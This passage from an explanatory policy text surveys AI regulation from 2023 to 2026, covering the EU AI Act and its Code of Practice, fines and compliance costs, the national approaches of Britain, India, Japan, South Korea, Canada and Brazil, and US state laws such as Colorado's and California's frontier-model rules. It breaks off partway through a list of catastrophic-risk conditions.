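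Systemic risk means large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools.

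A provider of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties. It must:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

The Act does not require permission to train or release a model, so it is less strict than the licence that Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate. But it is much stricter than Biden's reporting duties, because a provider must reduce the risks it finds.

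### The Code of Practice

The Act's instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is vague. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a Code of Practice to make it more specific, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

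Under the safety chapter, a company sets out in advance, in a safety framework, how much risk it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It then tests each model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. Outside evaluators normally take part. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. In 2025 companies were promising a regulator that they would test for loss of control, which had been the most disputed part of the argument about existential risk in 2023.

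Roughly two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers were also missing from that first list. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

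Meta must still meet the Act's duties even though it refused to sign the Code. Signing does not prove that a company meets those duties, because only an official European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance.

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for a large company is a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(fixed sum, percentage × turnover)

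Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the levels for AI systems, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives those for models. For a firm with €2 billion in turnover, they work out as follows:

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Maximum for this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million | 7%, or €140 million | €140 million |
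| High-risk or disclosure duties | €15 million | 3%, or €60 million | €60 million |
| Rules on general-purpose models | €15 million | 3%, or €60 million | €60 million |
| False or incomplete information about a system | €7.5 million | 1%, or €20 million | €20 million |

For the top three rows, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. For breaches concerning systems, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €700,000 for a banned practice, instead of €35 million. Fines for model providers are not reduced this way, so the same start-up could in theory owe €15 million if it broke the rules on general-purpose models.

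National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but only the European Commission enforces those for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, examine a model, order changes and take the model off the market. It says it prefers to talk with companies first and fine them if talks fail. It has been using its milder formal powers, for instance to question OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

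### What changed in July 2026

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to a decision that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines that applied even if they were not. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

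The amendment also added the bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. According to the European Union, a general image generator stays legal if its provider takes precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests for this material, and filtering its output. The provider must also respond when users get around these precautions.

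Other changes narrowed the Act or made it cheaper to follow:

- Machinery leaves the main high-risk regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must take measures to support staff in learning about it, with no set level to reach.
- All small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. Somewhat larger firms get simpler documentation and lower fines for most breaches.
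- Providers and deployers of any AI system may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. Before, only providers of high-risk systems could.

The last change removes an obstacle, because a company that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot measure whether its tool rejects one ethnic group more often than others. Many of New York's bias audits had this problem.

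Enforcement became more centralised. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including banks, police and courts. The Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators. If a company won't cooperate, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, which is about €274,000 a day for the firm with €2 billion in annual turnover. Giving one office the job should prevent disputes like the one over whether Italy or Ireland was responsible for OpenAI's privacy case.

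### What compliance might cost

Companies that wanted a delay often cited the cost of the high-risk rules. Most of the figures go back to 2021, when the Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate it. They took a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop, split each requirement into tasks, estimated the staff time and priced it at €32 an hour:

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
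|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost and is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the company would otherwise do none of these things. The Commission itself estimated €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the provider, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, and counted the cost of human oversight separately.

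A quality management system costs far more. For a company that has none, the researchers estimate that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm with ten high-risk systems could spread the set-up cost over all of them, at €19,000 to €33,000 each, but a start-up with one product would pay the full amount for it. This is the best evidence that the rules favour large companies, and it explains why the 2026 amendment simplified this duty for smaller ones.

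The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same research to warn that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS researchers replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of all AI. If they account for a tenth of AI spending, the extra cost is at most 1.7% of the total (0.17 × 0.1), excluding quality management.

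All of these are forecasts about a draft that legislators later changed. Nobody has measured the real cost of the high-risk rules, because they have never applied.

### The argument over the delay

The missing standards were the strongest reason to wait. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will consider "appropriate". The first standard appeared two months after the original deadline. Makers of biometric systems were in a worse position. Without standards they would have needed an outside assessor, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that approve assessors, so some makers could have been unable to sell a lawful product.

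Supporters of a delay also argued that Europe was falling behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had written a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission said its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total also covers changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity law. In his report, Draghi had also blamed Europe's weakness in technology on other things, including scarce venture capital and a divided market. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so they can explain only a small part of that weakness.

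Before the Commission published its proposal, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had called the planned package, which also covered privacy law, "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". On AI, critics objected that people would wait longer for protection against harm that governments had known about for years, and that companies that had prepared on time would gain nothing. The Act also lets the Commission write its own common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission did not use this option.

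The critics prevailed on some points. The Commission had wanted to end registration for systems that claim an exemption, which would have let a provider exempt itself without the public knowing. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement and only shortened the form, Cooley reports. They also restored the condition that companies may use sensitive data to look for bias only when strictly necessary.

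The delay also enlarged an exemption for existing products, a less visible effect that may matter more. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, and the delay gave vendors 16 more months to launch such products. Frequent updates will eventually bring many products under the rules, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old systems. The lack of standards was a much better reason for a later start than for a larger exemption, and legislators could have kept the original cut-off date for existing products.

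### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on staff knowledge |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties and the Commission's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and hidden marks for content generators already on sale before August 2026 |
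| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The rules in the first four rows of the table are now in force. The Commission can fine the developers of the largest models, which the 2021 proposal hardly mentioned. That proposal focused on software that scores borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants, but for another year such software has to comply only with the bans, any disclosure duties that apply, and older laws such as the GDPR. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems that they are already using when the rules start.

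## 2023 to 2026: countries that rely on existing regulators or light framework laws

While the EU was negotiating and then postponing parts of the AI Act, several other governments chose to legislate much less. Britain and India leave AI mainly to existing regulators. Japan passed a law that promotes AI and contains no fines, and South Korea passed one with a few binding duties and small fines. Canada and Brazil drafted laws closer to the EU's, but Canada's failed and Brazil's is still pending.

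### Britain: five principles and many regulators

The British government published a white paper in March 2023 that asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. It created no new regulator or offences. Ministers argued that the medicines regulator understands medical software better than a general AI agency would, and that a regulator can rewrite its guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute. They also worried that heavy rules would drive investment elsewhere.

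The principles have no legal force of their own, so their effect depends on what other laws a regulator can use. Finance is the easiest case. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks treat customers, explained how its existing rules match the principles. For a bank that scores loan applicants with AI, they work out roughly like this:

| Principle | What already binds the bank |
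|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Financial rules on risk controls and on keeping services running |
| Transparency | Privacy law, and a duty to communicate in a way customers understand |
| Fairness | The Equality Act 2010, and a duty to seek good outcomes for customers |
| Accountability | A regime that makes named senior managers personally responsible |
| Contestability and redress | A right to human review of fully automated decisions, and a free ombudsman |

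A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is in a much weaker position. Recruitment has no regulator like the Financial Conduct Authority and no ombudsman. The applicant can sue for discrimination in an employment tribunal, but must first suspect that software was involved and then find evidence of how it treats other people.

The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can do some of this work. In 2024 it reported on audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. The audits were voluntary, however, so a company that expected poor findings could have declined.

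A scandal in January 2026 showed that gaps between laws can matter. People were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and post them on X. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app, because of how the Act treats chatbots.

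Parliament later gave ministers a power to fill such gaps. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The government had not used the power by mid-October.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out the critics' case most fully. The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, found that many regulators handle some AI harms but nobody coordinates them, so people can be harmed and get no redress. It also objected that large developers can use their power to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the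 most dangerous uses.

A new regulator would not automatically do the job better. New York's hiring law had a department to enforce it, but enforcement was still weak. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, made a similar point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. His example supports spending on expert staff, but the inspectors also had a law to enforce.

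### The AI Security Institute

Britain's best-known AI institution, the AI Security Institute, operates without a dedicated AI law. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in 2025. Its main job is to test the most capable models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical specialists, a large number for a government body in this field.

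Its tests have measured how quickly the cyber abilities of frontier models are growing. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is about a fivefold increase in a year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). Most of the latest models were well ahead of that trend. A government that gets such figures early can warn hospitals and utilities before attackers have the same tools.

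The institute cannot fine anyone, delay a release or compel a company to hand over a model. The European Commission has been able to do all three since August 2026. In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access continued, but his statement implies that it had been in some doubt.

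The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that because cooperation is voluntary, companies do not have to give the institute new models, tell it about incidents or act when its assessment is worse than their own. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, recommended legal powers of access.

Such powers might achieve less in Britain than in the United States because, as the committee notes, most developers of advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could fine a company that sells a model in the country, but the company could respond by leaving a fairly small market. Companies have a reason to cooperate with the institute because it gives them a skilled outside test at no charge. That probably works well with companies that want to know about their models' faults, but less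 well with those in a hurry.

### The bill that never arrived

Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto for the 2024 election. After winning, it repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, but it has not introduced a bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government has struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

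Ministers have instead used a cybersecurity bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to it on AI, according to *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* in the trade publication Telecompaper. Telecompaper reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

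Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as far broader. If a power company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its models or order it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused. Both accounts can be right, because a clause that leaves the details for later can permit much more than ministers first intend. This also makes it fair for Smith to complain that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026).

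Smith worries more that rules will make Britain lose access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The British figure is weak evidence for her argument because Britain had no law on frontier models. The delays there must have had other causes, such as privacy law, online safety law or the companies' own priorities. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect the EU's additional rules may have, though the AI Act is only one of those rules.

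The business committee wants a dedicated AI safety and security bill, with compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release, but the government has not agreed to one. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but did not specify where legislation would be necessary. Australia has also relied largely on existing law. In November 2026 it announced a new regulator for frontier AI safety (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026).

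### India: guidelines first, rules for particular harms

India's information technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They contain seven principles adapted from those of a central bank committee, including "innovation over restraint". The ministry concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already covered many of the risks. The guidelines recommend a group of senior officials to coordinate ministries and regulators, a committee of experts to advise that group, and a national database of AI incidents. The coordinating group addresses the gaps that British critics complain about, but it has no power to compensate anyone.

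The government soon moved from guidance to binding rules where it saw an urgent problem. In February 2026 it amended its rules for internet platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated pictures, audio and video. It also gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that ignores these rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post.

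Defenders of India's approach can point out that the change took only about four months from the first draft. But a platform with three hours to decide will tend to delete first and check later, and people whose lawful posts disappear have little recourse. The amendment also does nothing for people rejected by a bank's or employer's software.

### Japan: a law without fines

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Most of it concerns the government's own work. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI, which the cabinet approved in December 2025.

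Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act does not define cooperation in detail and sets no penalty for refusing. If improper use of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate, then give the company guidance or advice and inform the public. Officials have said that in malicious cases this could include publishing the company's name.

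Japan's government gave two main reasons for leaving out fines. First, other laws already punish much of the harm. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court used existing law to convict a man who had written malicious software with help from generative AI. Second, Japan had been slow to adopt the technology, and officials feared that penalties would make cautious companies even more cautious. A government survey from the 2023 financial year found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

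Japan's low use of AI is weak evidence against fines, because neither Japan nor the United States had a national AI law for people to fear, while China had binding rules. Language, habits and the quality of the available products probably mattered more. But the figures explain why the Japanese government saw too little AI as a bigger danger than too much.

Publicity can change what companies do, as it seems to have done after *Gender Shades*, but it only works on companies that care about their reputation in Japan. Unlike a well-known bank, the anonymous maker of an app that undresses people in photographs does not.

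In an early test during the Grok scandal, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X in January 2026 to stop the chatbot from producing such images, and X restricted the feature that month. Many other governments were also pressing X, and some could fine it heavily, so it is unclear how much Japan's request contributed. A Japanese woman whose picture someone had altered could still sue or go to the police under older laws, but the new Act gave her no right to claim damages or compel a government investigation.

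### South Korea: a few duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like Japan's law, it promotes the industry, and amendments that came into force in July encourage public bodies to buy AI products. But it also imposes duties that resemble parts of the EU's Act:

| Who | Duty | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI | Directly |
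| Providers of generative AI | Label the output, more clearly if people could mistake it for something real | After ignoring an order |
| Providers of high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records | After ignoring an order |
| Developers of models above the compute threshold | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor for safety incidents | After ignoring an order |
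| Large foreign companies without an office in Korea | Appoint a local representative | Directly |

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a guide for companies, that a company must check before launch whether its product qualifies. If it cannot tell, it can ask the science ministry for a ruling. The EU leaves that judgement to providers, subject to later inspection, so the Korean procedure should give a small firm more certainty.

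The law covers developers and companies that build other firms' AI into their own products. For example, a shop that connects a language model to its customer-service chat has duties under the law. Lee notes that a company does not take on those duties just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

The safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's threshold. A model must also meet other conditions, such as using the most advanced technology. When the law took effect, the ministry said no Korean model yet qualified.

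The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A European firm with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules, more than 3,000 times as much. The Korean ministry can also order a provider to correct or suspend a service, which would hurt a large company far more than the fine. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate companies during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

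### What South Korea's first year has shown

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI began almost two years before the EU's equivalent rules will. They could have provided the first good evidence on what such rules cost and whether they prevent harm, but because of the grace period they have mostly provided evidence about guidance.

Many companies needed it. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by the industry group Startup Alliance, about a month before the law took effect, only 2% had a proper plan for complying. Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that Amazon's cloud business thinks other countries could learn from a first year that put guidance before punishment. Amazon has an interest in mild rules because it would have to follow them, but the argument is reasonable, since a regulator learns little by fining companies that could not work out what the law required.

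In November 2026, after ten months of guidance, the lawyer Kang Ji-won told an audience in Seoul that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026). Kang added that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

The definition of high-impact AI may also be very narrow. When the law took effect, officials indicated that a system would often fall outside the definition if a person made the final decision, and they gave highly automated vehicles as the clearest example of a system it covers. Such an exclusion would repeat the weakness of the GDPR's Article 22. If an employer kept a recruiter who approved whatever ranking a hiring tool produced, the heavier duties might not apply.

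Minbyun, an association of Korean human rights lawyers, had a different complaint about whom the Act protects. Its "users" include hospitals and banks that obtain AI systems, while patients and borrowers are often only "affected persons" with fewer protections. Affected persons can ask for an explanation of the result where technically possible, but the Act gives them no special route to compensation.

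South Korea's government has meanwhile continued to make separate rules for particular harms. In November 2026 it banned advertisements that use AI-generated experts to endorse products, as Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos report. Officials can apply that ban without deciding whether a fake doctor in an advertisement is "high-impact".

### Canada and Brazil: does the EU's model travel?

Korea adopted the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier uses but left out most of the penalties. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act included both. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have regulated "high-impact systems", with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences.

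The first draft left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so neither companies nor the people the law was supposed to protect could tell whether it would cover them. Critics also objected that the government had consulted too little and that the ministry promoting the AI industry would also enforce the law. The minister proposed a list of high-impact uses in late 2023, but by then the committee had to study a heavily revised bill. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

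The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, so its failure does not show that Canada rejected the EU's model. It might have passed if it had defined its central term from the start. But the government elected that April did not reintroduce it, and Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits.

Brazil has come closer, with Bill 2338, which the Senate approved in December 2024 and which is still pending in the Chamber of Deputies. It would ban some uses, put stricter duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company group's revenue in Brazil for each violation. The data protection authority would coordinate the existing sector regulators, so Brazil would keep some of the British design while filling its largest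 gap.

The bill would protect people affected by AI decisions more than the EU's Act does. They could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for a human to review it, and courts could ease their burden of proof in liability cases. The bill would also require AI developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training, a rule that artists supported and technology companies opposed.

To get the bill passed, senators removed the systems that select and recommend social media posts from the high-risk list, after opposition from the right, which feared censorship. Industry groups argue that the remaining duties would still be too expensive for Brazilian start-ups. They can now also point out that the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules until December 2027, which leaves Brazilian legislators without European experience to cite in response.

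## 2024 to 2026: American state laws and the attempt to override them

After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, no binding federal rule applied specifically to frontier models. Congress has legislated on narrow problems, such as the sharing of sexual images without consent, but not on AI in general. States can legislate on almost any subject unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents it, so most binding AI rules in the United States are state laws.

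States have enacted hundreds of AI laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), but most, such as those that set up study committees, place no duties on the companies that develop or use AI. The laws that do bind companies mostly concern automated decisions about people, the most capable models, and chatbots that talk to children.

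### Colorado's first law

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American law on automated decisions. The bill reached the state senate on 10 April and had passed both chambers by 8 May, only 28 days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system on grounds such as race, sex or age. Like the EU's AI Act, it covered "high-risk" systems and divided duties between the developer (called the "provider" in the EU act) and the deployer.

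Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Under this standard, a discriminatory result does not by itself break the law. A company breaks it by failing to take the precautions that a careful company would take. The law listed those precautions, and a court would presume that a company had been careful if it followed the list. A deployer had to:

- run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment of the system;
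- check every year that the system was not discriminating;
- tell people when it played a substantial part in an important decision about them;
- let them correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if technically feasible;
- tell the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, Colorado's law would have required companies to act on bad results. Its weak point was probably the requirement that companies report themselves, which would have given them a reason not to look very hard for problems.

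Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He objected to its "complex compliance regime", and technology companies lobbied against it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists xAI's grounds for challenging the act, including free speech and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that prevents states from unduly burdening interstate trade. xAI argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to rework a model's output to match the state's preferred views. This argument applies much better to a chatbot that answers political questions than to a system that scores loan applicants. A lender's score is closer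 to a business decision than to an opinion, and discrimination law has limited such decisions for decades.

No court has decided the point. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, which was the Trump administration's first legal action against a state AI law. The court then suspended enforcement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as a win for the administration. But Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for the pause, partly because legislators might replace the law before it took effect. Legislators passed a replacement within weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

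### Notice, explanation and human review

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the yearly checks. Its remaining rules affect, for example, someone who applies to rent a flat from a landlord who ranks applicants with software.

The landlord must tell applicants about the software, though a prominent notice on the website is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the landlord must provide a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. Rejected applicants can then ask for the product's name and developer, and for the kinds and sources of data it used. If the data wrongly include an eviction, the applicant can have that corrected. Applicants cannot demand a correction of the score, but they can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have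 training, look at the underlying evidence and have the authority to overrule the software, and must not simply default to its output.

The landlord must give her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with thousands of applicants will be tempted to argue that the review is not commercially reasonable.

The law covers more software than the GDPR's Article 22 or Local Law 144, because it applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, for example by ranking people. But it has large exemptions. Insurers mostly follow a separate state law, most health providers have only light duties, and activities related to fraud prevention are exempt. A model that flagged benefit claims as suspicious, as the Dutch tax authority's did, might therefore not be covered.

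The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the new version, a rejected tenant learns why the software ranked her low, but nobody has to find out whether it ranks women or black applicants lower in general. She can still sue under older discrimination law, and the new act helps a little by making developers liable for their share of the fault and voiding contracts that shift this liability to the other party. British parliamentarians have complained about such contracts.

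Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for enforcement, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The start date is also uncertain in practice. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that the attorney general published draft rules in August and that business groups asked him for changes and more time at a hearing in October. The court's order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* explains that the order bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Enforcement was still on hold in early October,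 according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislators were more concerned with catastrophe. In August 2024 they passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

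Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that small specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, that large models doing harmless work would face strict rules, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and appointed experts to advise on them. Other critics said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and a barrier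 to open models, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection to regulating by size applies to that law too, so that objection can hardly have decided his veto. The bigger change was to the duties, which no longer include a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing dangerous models or compulsory audits. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

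### The three frontier laws

New York and Illinois followed California. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315, which had almost unanimous support from both parties, on 6 July 2026.

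All three laws apply to frontier developers, defined as those who train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train the world's largest model and have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on the model and reporting incidents.

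The table draws on Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Public safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
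| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

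The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
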